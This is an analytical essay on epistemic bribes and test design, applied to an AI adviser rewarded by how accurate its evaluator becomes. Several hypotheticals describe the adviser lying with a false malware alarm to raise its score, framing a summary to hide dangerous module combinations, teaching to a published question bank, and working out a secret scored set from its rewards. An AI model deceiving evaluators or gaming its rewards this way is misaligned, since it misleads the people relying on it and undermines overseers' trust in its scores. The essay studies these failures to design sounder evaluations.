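Hilary Greaves published an example in 2013 in which a false belief seems to gain more accuracy than it loses. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) quote it in full in *Accuracy and the Imps*. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. Each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that there is, each comes out with probability one half, and if she is certain that there isn't, all ten come out.

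If Emily believes that the child in front of her is there, her Brier penalty is zero on that child and 0.25 on each of the ten others, for a total of 2.5. If she can convince herself that the child isn't there, her penalty is 1 on that child and zero on the others, because she can be certain that they will come out. The false belief therefore gets the lower penalty on these eleven propositions, and it would do so with any number of children above four in the summerhouse.

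Greaves used the case to argue against the view that people should have whichever beliefs are most accurate, since it seems plainly irrational to deny that a child in full view exists. Philosophers call offers like this "epistemic bribes".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* gives an example of a bribe without mind-reading children, taken from Richard Fumerton. Someone with no evidence for God's existence believes in God anyway, to improve his chances of a large grant from a religious funder. With the money, he can discover many truths he would otherwise miss.

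Emily and the grant applicant both have to fool themselves, and Joyce and Weatherson doubt that people can do this at will. An adviser doesn't face that difficulty, because it fools somebody else. Suppose it falsely tells the security manager that module 3 contains malicious code. Alarmed, she removes module 3 without testing it and has the other nine scored modules tested. Her penalty on module 3 rises from 0.25 to 1, a loss of 0.75, but her penalty on each of the other nine falls from 0.25 to zero, a total gain of 2.25. The adviser earns the net gain of 1.5, compared with 0.9 for message A.

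The false message now earns a higher reward than the true one, rather than just an equal reward. This happens even though the false belief is on the scored list, so adding the question that would expose the lie isn't enough to remove the incentive to lie.

The adviser gains from this trade only if the truth would have been less effective. If message A had persuaded the manager to test all ten modules, she would have gained 0.25 on each, and the adviser would have earned 2.5 without lying. But a specific alarm may well prompt more action than a general statistic. An adviser could also do this without scheming. If it sometimes raises false alarms by accident, and these tend to be followed by higher scores, training will reinforce them.

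The bribe can pay even under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood. Emily can avoid that penalty by stopping short of certainty. If she lowers her credence in the child in front of her from 1 to 0.05, her expected log penalty, summed over the eleven propositions, falls from about 6.9 to about 4.2. Konek and Levinstein (2017) point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that for any measure of accuracy, someone can devise a case in which such a bribe pays.

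### Counting conjunctions too

Joyce and Weatherson reply that Greaves's list of eleven propositions is cherry-picked. Anyone with opinions on these propositions is committed to opinions on everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". One such compound proposition is that the child on the grass and the first child from the summerhouse are either both outside or both not. If Emily takes the bribe, her credence in this proposition will fall from 0.5 to 0, even though it will be true. The bribe would make her more accurate about other compound propositions, so we have to count them all to find out whether it would make her more accurate overall.

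The eleven propositions can be true or false in 2,048 combinations. If Emily is honest, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 combinations that include the child on the grass, and her Brier score over the combinations is about 1. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a single false combination, and her score is 2. The average penalty per proposition over the full algebra is a quarter of that score, or about 0.25 for the honest belief and 0.5 for the false one.

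Emily scores 0.5 because the combination she believes in and the actual one give the same truth value to half of the compound propositions and opposite values to the rest. She is exactly right on the first half and as wrong as she could be on the second. Joyce and Weatherson prove that nobody with coherent credences can have a worse Brier score. They also show that the honest belief does better under a wide range of other proper scores that treat all propositions alike.

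The proof applies only to someone who gives up a truth and becomes certain of one completely specific falsehood. Milder bribes can still improve a person's expected score. In one example, Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, and these match the actual chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition will become certain and she will know it. This adds 0.0001 to her expected Brier penalty on the first proposition and removes 0.25 from her expected penalty on the second.

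The following calculation shows that a mild bribe even works in the Garden of Epistemic Imps. The scores are expected values, and for each of the other ten children, Emily's credence that the child will come out matches the chance of it.

| Credence in the child in front of her | Chance that each other child comes out | Total penalty, eleven propositions | Average penalty, full algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
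| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.2498 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.2485 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5000 |

Counting everything stops Emily from denying the child outright, but she still does slightly better to doubt her own eyes.

The reply has another problem. When Emily takes the bribe, she is wrong about one child and right about ten, yet her score over the full algebra is the same as if she had been wrong about all eleven. The security manager's case makes this harder to accept. Before the false alarm, she knew nothing about the ten scored modules. Afterwards, she is wrong about one and right about nine. Her score on the list improves by 1.5, but her score on the combinations worsens by about 1, from about 1 to 2. Most companies would prefer the manager who is right about nine modules. Dunn's example of the three true propositions raised the same problem.

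Joyce and Weatherson allow that there might be practical reasons to become more accurate on a few salient propositions and less accurate on compound propositions that are hard to state, but they deny that doing so would be justified on grounds of accuracy. A developer usually has practical purposes, and so has less reason than they do to care about the compounds.

Their reply is more convincing as a warning about short lists. Which of two people scores better can depend on which propositions we count, even with ordinary questions. In another of their examples, Ankita and Bojan forecast the week's weather. Ankita is sure that there will be one storm, with a 75% chance that it arrives on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it arrives on Thursday. Bojan gives no chance of rain on any day. The storm arrives on Thursday. Over the seven daily questions, Bojan's total penalty is 1 and Ankita's is 1.125,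 so he scores better, although she knew that a storm was coming and he didn't. If we add the question of whether there will be a storm that week, his penalty rises to 2 and hers stays at 1.125.

Joyce and Weatherson note that meteorologists score rain forecasts day by day. An adviser paid on the daily questions would earn more for passing on Bojan's forecast than Ankita's. A developer can easily add the question about the storm but can't ask about every compound proposition, so any practical scored set will be more like Greaves's eleven propositions than the full algebra.

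### Whether such trades are ever acceptable

Konek and Levinstein defend the accuracy-first view differently. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when he buys margarine, the mistake is in her record. Beliefs, like the detective's record, are good to the extent that they fit the world, while actions are good to the extent that they change the world in the way someone wants. If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is a good action, but it would leave her with an irrational belief, because the belief wouldn't fit the world.

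This may well be right about Emily, but it doesn't help a developer. Sending a message is an action, and the adviser's reward depends on the message's effects. On Konek and Levinstein's own account, raising the false alarm about module 3 is a good action for an adviser that wants the highest score. We also can't count on the manager to notice anything irrational about her belief, because she doesn't know the alarm is false.

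In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013), Selim Berker objects to the trade itself. He compares it with cases from ethics, such as a sheriff who frames an innocent man to protect others from an angry mob. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores "the separateness of persons" because it treats harming one person for another's benefit like asking someone to put up with pain for their own benefit. Berker says moral theories tend to allow such trades if they start from things that are valuable for their own sake, let those things conflict, and settle the conflicts by adding up the value. Theories that judge beliefs by their total accuracy have the same structure. Berker takes no side on the sheriff, but he thinks whether someone should believe a proposition never depends on what believing it would do for her other beliefs.

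Joyce and Weatherson think this goes too far. Suppose Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. If he changes both to 0.5, his total Brier penalty will fall from 0.52 to 0.50 whatever the weather. Advising him to do this is sound, even though one of the two credences will become less accurate. He could refuse on the grounds that nobody should sacrifice accuracy on one proposition for accuracy on another, but Joyce and Weatherson suspect that anyone who rejects all such trades will also have to reject the accuracy arguments for the laws of probability.

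The same difficulty arises if a developer builds Berker's principle into the reward, for instance by giving no reward whenever a scored belief becomes less accurate. That would stop the false alarm about module 3, but it would also stop message A, which raises the manager's credence that each of two unsafe modules is safe from 0.5 to 0.8. Almost all honest advice about uncertain matters makes some beliefs less accurate.

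Berker's principle is easier to apply to the adviser's claims than to the evaluator's scores. The developer could ask whether the adviser had good grounds for each claim, regardless of how the claim affected her other beliefs. The adviser had grounds for both rates in message A and none for the alarm about module 3. This seems the right distinction, but the developer can't draw it from the manager's answers. Somebody has to read the messages and find out what evidence the adviser had.

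One of two standard replies listed by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to accept such trades and try to explain why they only seem wrong. Perhaps the lie was worth it if the manager ends up right about nine modules and wrong about one. This is more plausible for Emily than for the manager, because Emily has no other beliefs in Greaves's story for the falsehood to affect. The manager might stop buying from the supplier of module 3, or accuse its staff of sabotage. The trade looks worthwhile partly because the developer has not scored the manager's beliefs about the supplier and its staff.

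### Changing the framing

Suppose modules 3 and 7 are each safe alone, but together they let an outsider read the company's files. The manager had planned to test the modules in combination. The adviser then sends her a summary that contains the same two rates as message A and describes the modules one at a time. After reading it, she thinks of her task as sorting twenty modules into safe and unsafe, and drops the combined tests.

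Her credence in the safety of each module is the same as it would have been after message A alone, so her score is the same too, whether the developer scores ten modules or all twenty. Scoring conjunctions as well makes no difference, because the full algebra contains only propositions built from those on the original list. It includes "modules 3 and 7 are each safe" but not "modules 3 and 7 are safe together".

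The developer could add a question about whether any two modules are dangerous together. But, like the question about bacteria, it would suggest the possibility to her. Her score might then show no damage, even if she would never have returned to the combined tests without being asked.

The experiment on car faults gives some reason to expect people to be vulnerable to this, since participants mostly did not account for the possibilities that the researchers had left off the list. The manager is in a slightly better position because she had already thought of the combined tests, but in a field she knew less well she would have to rely on the adviser's list alone.

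Training can produce a misleading framing without any deception. If all the scored questions are about single modules, a sentence about combinations takes up space without improving the adviser's score, so the adviser will tend to organise its summaries in the same way as the developer's list. In this respect the new framing resembles neglect, but it also makes the manager less likely to look for gaps that she might otherwise notice and fill.

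The manager may also have no false belief to correct. She could answer every question about the modules as well as before, including the one about combinations, if someone asked her. A developer can't simply forbid advisers to influence how people frame a subject, because every summary has to divide its subject in some way. Describing the modules one at a time would be sensible for a manager who planned to install only one of the twenty.

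## The case for announcing the questions

Announcing the questions in advance has advantages, and in some conditions it gets more useful work out of the adviser. It also lets the adviser neglect or distort whatever won't be scored, which is a reason to keep the questions secret.

Announcing the questions focuses effort on them. If a city publishes fifty questions about a bridge, the adviser has a strong reason to make sure the engineer's beliefs about those fifty are accurate. If the questions cover the faults that could make the bridge collapse, accurate beliefs about them may be worth more than slightly better beliefs about a thousand topics.

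Anyone can also check a public list. A driver can notice that it leaves out the piers, and another engineer can point out a wrong answer or three questions that amount to one. The evaluator also knows which of her beliefs somebody has verified, so she can be more careful about the rest of the summary.

Phelps, in *Teaching to the test*, recounts a court case over a test that didn't match what schools taught. Florida had withheld high school diplomas from students who failed a commercial test, and ten of them sued. A study found a wide gap between what the test covered and what the state's schools taught, and a federal court ordered Florida to stop withholding diplomas for at least four years while new students worked through a revised curriculum. The case supports telling people what subjects a test will cover, but telling them the questions needs a further argument, which comes from economics.

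### Lazear's model

Lazear, in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (working paper 2004, journal version 2006), asks whether a city should tell drivers where its police are. If there are very few police and nobody knows where they are, drivers may decide to speed everywhere. Announcing the locations would make drivers slow down there, though they would speed everywhere else.

Suppose there are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If the locations are secret, the expected fine per mile is KG/Z, so drivers speed everywhere if KG/Z is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the city announces the locations, drivers obey the limit on the G patrolled miles, as long as K is more than V, and speed on the rest. Announcing is therefore better when

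KG/Z < V < K.

For example, with 10 officers on 100 miles of road and a $200 fine, the expected fine is $20 a mile if the officers' locations are secret. If speeding is worth $30 a mile to drivers, secrecy deters nobody, while announcing the locations protects 10 miles. If it is worth $15, secrecy protects all 100 miles and announcing still protects only 10.

In the version for exams, the miles become n items of knowledge, the officers become m exam questions, V is the effort of learning an item, and K is what a student loses by not knowing the answer to a question. If the questions are secret, each item has probability m/n of being on the exam. Students learn everything if V is less than Km/n and nothing if it is more. If the teacher announces the questions, students learn only those m items, provided V is less than K.

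The teacher can also choose something in between by announcing that only some items are eligible for the exam. Lazear gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada. If a fraction q of the items is eligible, the expected penalty on each eligible item is

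X = Km/(qn).

A shorter list raises the penalty per item but removes any reason to learn the other items. To see which effect is larger, let J(X) be the fraction of items that cost less than X to learn. The number of items learned is qn × J(X). Since qn equals Km/X, this is

Km × J(X)/X.

Km is fixed, so the teacher should choose the list that makes J(X)/X as large as possible. If most items are hard to learn, J rises increasingly fast as the penalty grows, and it is best to announce the exact questions. If most are easy, J rises quickly at first and then levels off, and it is best to make every item eligible. Lazear also weighs the effort of learning against its benefits, but this doesn't change the answer in his two main examples. Both have 100 items, 10 questions and a penalty of 0.5, and the effort needed to learn an item ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of items learned,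 calculated from his assumptions.

| Learning costs | Questions announced | Questions secret |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Mostly low | 7.5 | 9.75 |

Lazear thinks this explains some school practices. Young children, who find learning hard, know exactly which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. By the same reasoning, a teacher who wants students to learn the hardest part of a course should tell them it will probably be on the exam. Teachers who enjoy teaching have less need for announced questions, because they will cover much of the material even if the expected penalty for skipping it is very small.

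### Applying the model to an adviser

Lazear wrote about students and teachers. The following application to an adviser extends his model and does not describe how any AI system has behaved.

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 questions and will score the evaluator on 50 of them. The adviser earns 10 for each scored answer it corrects. Informing the evaluator about a question also has a drawback, such as using up space in the message or incurring the developer's penalty for length.

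If the 50 questions are secret, each question in the pool has a 5% chance of counting, so putting it right is worth 0.5 on average. If the developer announces the 50, each is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing. If the developer instead announces a shortlist of 400 from which the 50 will come, each question on it is worth 1.25.

| Cost of informing the evaluator, per question | All 1,000 eligible | Shortlist of 400 | Exact 50 announced |
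|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 answers put right | 400 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 400 | 50 |

At a cost of 1, complete secrecy secures no answers and announcing the questions secures 50. At a cost of 0.4, secrecy secures all 1,000. The shortlist does much better than announcing the exact questions in both rows, and at a cost of 1 the developer could extend it to just under 500 questions before the adviser stopped trying. Announcing the exact 50 is the best policy only when informing the evaluator costs nearly as much as a scored answer earns.

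A developer can also change the reward. If each scored answer earned 25 instead of 10, the expected reward for each question in the pool would be 1.25, and secrecy would secure all 1,000 answers even if each took effort equal to 1 unit of reward. Lazear similarly argues that a school free to set its teachers' pay should make every item eligible and raise the penalty until a teacher's expected loss on each item equals the value of learning it. School boards rarely have that freedom, but an AI developer can set the reward directly in the training program.

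Raising the reward won't help if the limit is how much the evaluator can take in. If the engineer has one afternoon, and time to take in only fifty answers, a larger reward won't let her take in a thousand. Naming the fifty that matter most is then better than letting the adviser guess. This seems the best reason for announcing questions to an AI adviser, but it depends on someone having chosen the fifty well.

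### What the model leaves out

Untested items do no harm in Lazear's model. Students who ignore irregular polygons know as little about them as before, so an announced exam is always at least as good as no exam. An adviser, however, can do harm on the unscored questions.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a credence of 0.5 on all 1,000 questions, and the adviser makes her certain of the right answer to each of the announced 50. Her Brier penalty falls by 0.25 on each, a total gain of 12.5. If the same message moves her credence on each of the other 950 questions just 1.3 percentage points in the wrong direction, her penalty on those questions rises by about 12.5, which cancels the gain. The false generalisation about the software modules raised the security manager's penalty by 0.27 on each unscored question. An increase of that size on 950 questions would total about 257, roughly twenty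 times the gain, and the developer would have done better to offer no reward.

Lazear also assumes that learning one item doesn't affect the cost of learning another, which he admits is unrealistic, because calculus is easier to learn after algebra. Advice often works the same way. Suppose one explanation of how water damages steel would settle 100 of the questions in the pool and costs 5 to convey. Under secrecy, those questions are worth 0.5 each, or 50 together, so the adviser will include the explanation, even though answering them one at a time would cost 100 and not be worthwhile. When knowledge is connected, secrecy works at higher costs than the table shows.

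Lazear also assumes that every item is equally easy to test. He knows that incentives can draw effort towards whatever is easy to measure, but he sets the problem aside. He thinks critics of school tests mostly worry about topics that examiners could test and don't, such as those polygons, and that most pupils need basic reading and arithmetic, which are easy to test. This is reasonable for schools but less so for an adviser, because announcing the questions doesn't let the developer include ones whose answers it can't check.

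Finally, the model treats the exam only as an incentive. People also use exam results to judge how much someone knows, and announcing the questions makes the results misleading. With the 50 questions announced, the evaluator would get a perfect score while knowing the answers to only 5% of the pool. School systems have had this problem for decades, even without announcing the questions.

### Score inflation in schools

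American states are supposed to write new test questions every year, but the new ones tend to resemble the old. Lazear notes that higher stakes give the people being tested more reason to find out what will be on the test. Teachers can do this by looking at past tests.

Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, studied results for individual questions on three states' mathematics and English tests. Each state had a list of standards, the skills pupils were supposed to learn. A few standards regularly accounted for a large share of the points, and the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years. We would expect this if teachers had concentrated on the predictable parts of the test, although they may have stressed some of those skills anyway.

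Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know. Researchers look for it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has much reason to prepare for. Lazear describes an early study by Daniel Koretz and colleagues of what happens when schools switch tests. Pupils did worse on the new test at first, and then scores rose over the years. Pupils who then took the old test did worse on it than on the new one, and worse than pupils had done before the switch. The schools seem to have replaced one set of test-specific knowledge with another.

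The most detailed figures come from Texas, where pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to finish high school and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared gains on the TAAS with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). The NAEP tests a sample of pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover much more of the subject.

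They measured gains in standard deviations, which put different tests on a common scale. (For comparison, being in a small class instead of a large one raised third-grade reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25.) Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour on the NAEP. On the TAAS, the groups' gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Eighth-grade mathematics gains were also very large on the TAAS but only slightly above the national trend on the NAEP.

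The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. In 1998, the reading gap between white and black fourth graders was one standard deviation on the NAEP and had grown slightly since 1994. On the TAAS, it was about half as large and had been shrinking quickly.

Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth-graders' mathematics scores on the NAEP rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 from 1992 to 1996, well above the national increase but much less than the rise on the TAAS. Lazear's supporters could cite this as learning that the test produced, but we can't be sure how much of the gain it caused, because the period began two years before Texas had fully introduced the TAAS.

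Klein and colleagues don't know why the results differ. They think it plausible that schools spent a great deal of time on narrow preparation, since each year's TAAS looked much like the last. The tests might simply measure different skills, but they doubt that reading and mathematics could be very different in Texas. Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count, but that would lower scores every year and shouldn't have much effect on the gains.

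In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney found an even sharper contrast among older pupils. From 1994 to 1997, the share of pupils who passed all three parts of the TAAS graduation test rose by 20%, while the share who passed all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This comparison is weaker than the one with the NAEP because the same pupils did not necessarily take both tests.

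Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the other two (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88), but their results were almost unrelated to their TAAS results (−0.07 to 0.21). The schools were not a representative sample, and this finding has not held up well. In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence used data on all eligible pupils in the state's public schools and found moderate to high correlations between TAAS scores and scores on another standard test, the Stanford-9. Those correlations don't explain the difference in gains, though, because the TAAS would still rank schools correctly if every school's score rose by the same undeserved amount.

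### Whether teaching to a good test is teaching the subject

Defenders of testing reply that if a test covers what pupils should know, preparing them for it is just teaching. Phelps asks how a responsible teacher could avoid teaching to a test that thoroughly covers the official standards. According to Education Week (2008), the policy analyst Kevin Carey attributes differences between state and national results to mismatched standards. In his view, pupils learned what their state required but the national test covered different material.

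Koretz disagrees, arguing in Education Week (2008) that scores can become inflated even if every question on a test is good, because teachers can still neglect other material the scores are supposed to represent. One of the worst known cases was KIRIS, a Kentucky testing programme designed around the state's own standards. For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers there, who credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Teachers' opinions are weaker evidence than an audit test, but these teachers had little reason to play down their own results.

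The defenders' reply is correct if the test covers everything that matters. When a spelling test includes every word a class is supposed to learn, students who study for it neglect nothing. The reply gets weaker as the test covers less of the subject, and fifty questions about a bridge cover very little of what an engineer needs to know. According to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, Koretz instead recommends loosening the connection between tests and standards, partly to make the tests harder to predict.

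Phelps's second reply is that researchers have blamed high stakes for score inflation caused by poor security. In the 1980s, a doctor named John Cannell discovered that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. Phelps points out that nothing depended on these tests. Schools often gave the same questions year after year, and teachers got to know them. College entrance and professional licensing exams have high stakes, tight security and frequent changes of questions, and Phelps says they show no inflation. He also dismisses the early study by Koretz and colleagues because they never named the school district, so nobody can repeat it.

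Koretz told Tes, a British magazine for teachers, that a test can have high stakes without formal rewards or punishments, as long as teachers believe that scores are what will matter for them. That may explain Cannell's results. But even if Phelps is right, his argument doesn't support announcing questions, because the exams he praises keep their questions secret, while the questions on the exams he criticises had in effect become known.

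### A public bank of questions

The economist Eric Hanushek proposes a compromise in Education Next's *Why Not Have Open Tests?* Schools would publish a large bank of questions, perhaps 1,500 for fourth-grade mathematics, covering the subject from basic to advanced. A computer would give each pupil a random selection, with harder or easier questions depending on their answers so far. Teachers could teach to the test as much as they liked, because the test would be the curriculum. The public could find and correct bad questions, and stealing the questions would be pointless.

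In Lazear's terms, every question in the bank is eligible, but nobody knows which ones will come up. Hanushek's model is the written test for American private pilots, set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He argues that the efficient way to prepare is to learn the underlying ideas, because anyone who tries to memorise the answers will easily get confused.

Casner, Jones and colleagues (2004) tested this in *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests*. The FAA had published its questions since the mid-1980s. The private pilot bank contained 915 questions, and each applicant answered 60 of them. FAA records already suggested that some applicants were memorising answers. Applicants took 73 minutes on average, but one finished in two minutes. On a question that required a long fuel calculation, applicants took 569 seconds on average, but one took six seconds. The fast applicants might have understood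 the material first and memorised the answers to save time, so the researchers needed a more direct test.

Forty-eight student pilots who had just taken the FAA test, most of them on the same day, each took one of two new tests that mixed real FAA questions with altered ones. Shuffling the answers or rewording the question made no difference, but larger changes did.

| Type of question | Average score |
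|---|---|
| Original FAA question on a skill, such as reading a weather report | 87.9% |
| Same skill with different data | 73.8% |
| Original FAA question on a fact or concept | 87.5% |
| New question on the same concept | 64.6% |

The new questions might have been harder, although three flight instructors had agreed that they weren't. Some students may also have been unwilling to work through unfamiliar problems after a long exam. Even so, a 23-point fall on concepts the bank already covered is large, and it left the average below the passing mark.

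The random draw partly worked, since the students averaged almost 90% on the original questions without knowing which ones they would face. But they had learned the bank, and only some of that knowledge carried over to questions outside it. In July 2003, the FAA began releasing only examples of each type of skills question and using different data in the real test. The FAA stopped publishing its question banks altogether in 2008, according to *Questions About FAA Questions*, a page from Gold Seal, a company that sells pilot training. General Aviation News (2011) reported that failure rates on some of the tests had risen significantly within a month, apparently because the FAA had changed the questions.

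A larger bank might work better. Suppose a student needs two minutes to memorise each answer and 100 hours to understand the subject. Memorising is quicker for any bank of fewer than 3,000 questions, so 915 would be too few. But a large bank protects less well against an AI adviser, which can store far more answers than any student. It could give the evaluator a long list of answers, or a summary fitted to the bank, and the developer would see excellent scores in either case.

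A developer who publishes a bank should therefore audit it as Casner and colleagues did, by writing new questions that fall between the published ones and comparing the evaluator's gains on the two sets. If she improves much less on the new questions, the adviser has been teaching to the bank. The audit should not affect the adviser's reward. The NAEP results were informative because Texas teachers had no reason to prepare their pupils for that test.

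## The case for drawing the questions at random and in secret

Student pilots could learn the FAA's question bank because the FAA had published it. A developer could instead keep the bank private and draw questions at random only after the adviser has sent its message, so that the adviser can't tailor the message to those questions. As long as any question in the bank could come up, the adviser does best on average by making the evaluator more accurate across the whole bank.

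### Why the reward covers the whole pool

Let gᵢ be the evaluator's accuracy gain on question i after a particular message. Suppose the developer draws one question, with probability qᵢ of drawing question i, and pays the adviser the gain on that question. The adviser's expected reward is then

q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … = Σqᵢgᵢ,

which is the gain over the whole pool, weighted by the probabilities. If every question is equally likely, it is the plain average. Drawing several questions in the same way and averaging the gains leaves the expected reward unchanged but makes the actual reward less erratic.

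The security manager's three messages each scored 0.09 a question when the developer asked only about modules 1 to 10. When questions are drawn uniformly from all twenty modules, message A, which is true and covers both groups, scores 0.09 on average. Message B, which leaves out modules 11 to 20, scores 0.045, and message C, the false generalisation, scores −0.09. The small penalty for length had put message C ahead, but now message A stays first after the penalty, with 0.075 against 0.037 for B and −0.096 for C.

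A developer may want a question to count for more or less than its chance of being drawn. If checking an answer about the piers requires a diver, the developer can draw those questions a tenth as often as the others and multiply the gain by ten whenever one comes up. If question i has probability qᵢ of being drawn and gain gᵢ, multiplying the gain by wᵢ/qᵢ makes the expected reward Σwᵢgᵢ, for any weights wᵢ the developer chooses. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Every question with a nonzero weight must have some chance of being drawn, because the method divides by that chance.

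The same requirement appears in research on decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each action an organisation might take. The organisation uses the forecasts to choose one action and never learns whether the forecasts about the others were right. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that such a market is strictly proper if and only if the organisation chooses at random and every action has some chance of being chosen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes their payment method, which divides each score by the probability of choosing the action taken. An adviser's effect on a question that isn't drawn is like a forecast about an action that wasn't taken.

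### When the result holds

The argument needs four conditions, and a developer could easily break any of them.

The draw must not depend on the message. If the developer draws questions only on topics that the summary covers, the adviser can avoid questions about the piers by never mentioning them. Some dependence is harmless, however, if the developer knows each question's resulting probability of being drawn and divides its score by that probability. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know how the choice of action depends on their reports, provided they trust that every action has a chance of being chosen.

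The developer must also be able to find the true answer to any question drawn. If the developer draws again whenever an answer is unavailable, the questions without available answers have zero probability of being scored, even though they are still on the list.

The adviser must have no influence over the pool. If the engineer writes the questions after reading a summary about the deck, most of them will probably be about the deck. A secret pool also gives much less protection if the company training the adviser can read it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test language models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, whose models Epoch tests, commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that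 Epoch was then finalising. Epoch does not accuse OpenAI of misusing this access.

Finally, asking a question must not change the answer, for instance by prompting the engineer to look up the condition of the piers. If the developer wants scores from before the message is read, a separate group can supply them, so that the engineer doesn't see the questions until she has read the message.

As in Lazear's model, the reward must also be large enough for the adviser to bother with questions that are unlikely to come up.

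### How many questions it takes

A single question gives the right reward on average but is weak evidence about any particular message. Message A loses 0.39 on one draw in five, and message C gains 0.21 on half of its draws. This noise matters less in training, where luck tends to even out over many messages, than when someone is deciding whether an adviser is good enough to use.

A standard result called Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size that is always sufficient. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use it for quantities between 0 and 1. If someone takes n independent random draws, the chance that their average is off by τ or more is at most

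2 × exp(−2τ²n).

On a yes/no question, a Brier gain lies between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as the interval from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 in the gain corresponds to τ = 0.05. For 95% confidence, we set the bound on the probability of a larger error to 0.05 and get n ≈ 740 questions.

| What the developer wants to estimate, with 95% confidence | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| One message's average gain, to within 0.1 | 740 |
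| One message's average gain, to within 0.05 | 2,950 |
| One message's average gain, to within 0.01 | 74,000 |
| The gains of a million fixed messages, all to within 0.1 | 3,500 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the pool. They are also conservative, because they cover gains as extreme as −1 and 1. If the gains in a large pool were like those from message A, which are all 0.21 or −0.39, a standard approximation suggests that about 22 questions would be enough to get within 0.1. The log score is harder to handle because its penalties have no upper limit, so the developer would first have to cap them.

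The last row of the table is for a developer who scores a million messages on the same sample and picks the best. The winner's score will probably be partly luck. To be 95% sure that none of the million scores is off by more than 0.1, the developer multiplies the bound on the chance of a large error by a million, which raises n to about 3,500. Scoring a million messages instead of one takes less than five times as many questions, because the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

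This calculation is valid only if the messages are fixed before anyone scores them on the sample. An adviser in training doesn't meet that condition, because earlier rewards influence each new message.

### How a secret set leaks

Good questions with known answers are hard to produce, so a developer will be tempted to draw one secret set and keep using it. The evaluator can then learn from its rewards which questions are in the set.

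Suppose the set contains 50 questions from a pool of 1,000. The evaluator is an AI model that starts afresh for each message with a credence of 0.5 on every question, and moves to 0.8 on any claim the adviser makes. The adviser sends a message containing one claim, about question 1. If the average gain is zero, question 1 is not in the set. If it is in the set, the gain is 0.0042 when the claim is true and −0.0078 when it is false. After 1,000 such messages, one about each question in the pool, the adviser knows which 50 questions are in the set and how to answer them, without ever having been shown the set.

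Training can produce a messier version of this even if the adviser doesn't plan it, because sentences that happen to raise the score become more common, whether or not they would help on the other 950 questions.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 20,000 imaginary cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a yes/no label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They split the cases into a training set and a holdout, a set kept aside for checking results. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a prediction rule, and tested the rule on the same holdout. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate, but it did no better than chance on fresh data.

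Their remedy, a procedure called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but can use the holdout only through Thresholdout.

1. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as a rule's accuracy, and the procedure calculates its average on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which includes a little random noise, the analyst receives only the training average.
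3. If they differ by more, the analyst receives the holdout average with random noise added, and the procedure subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

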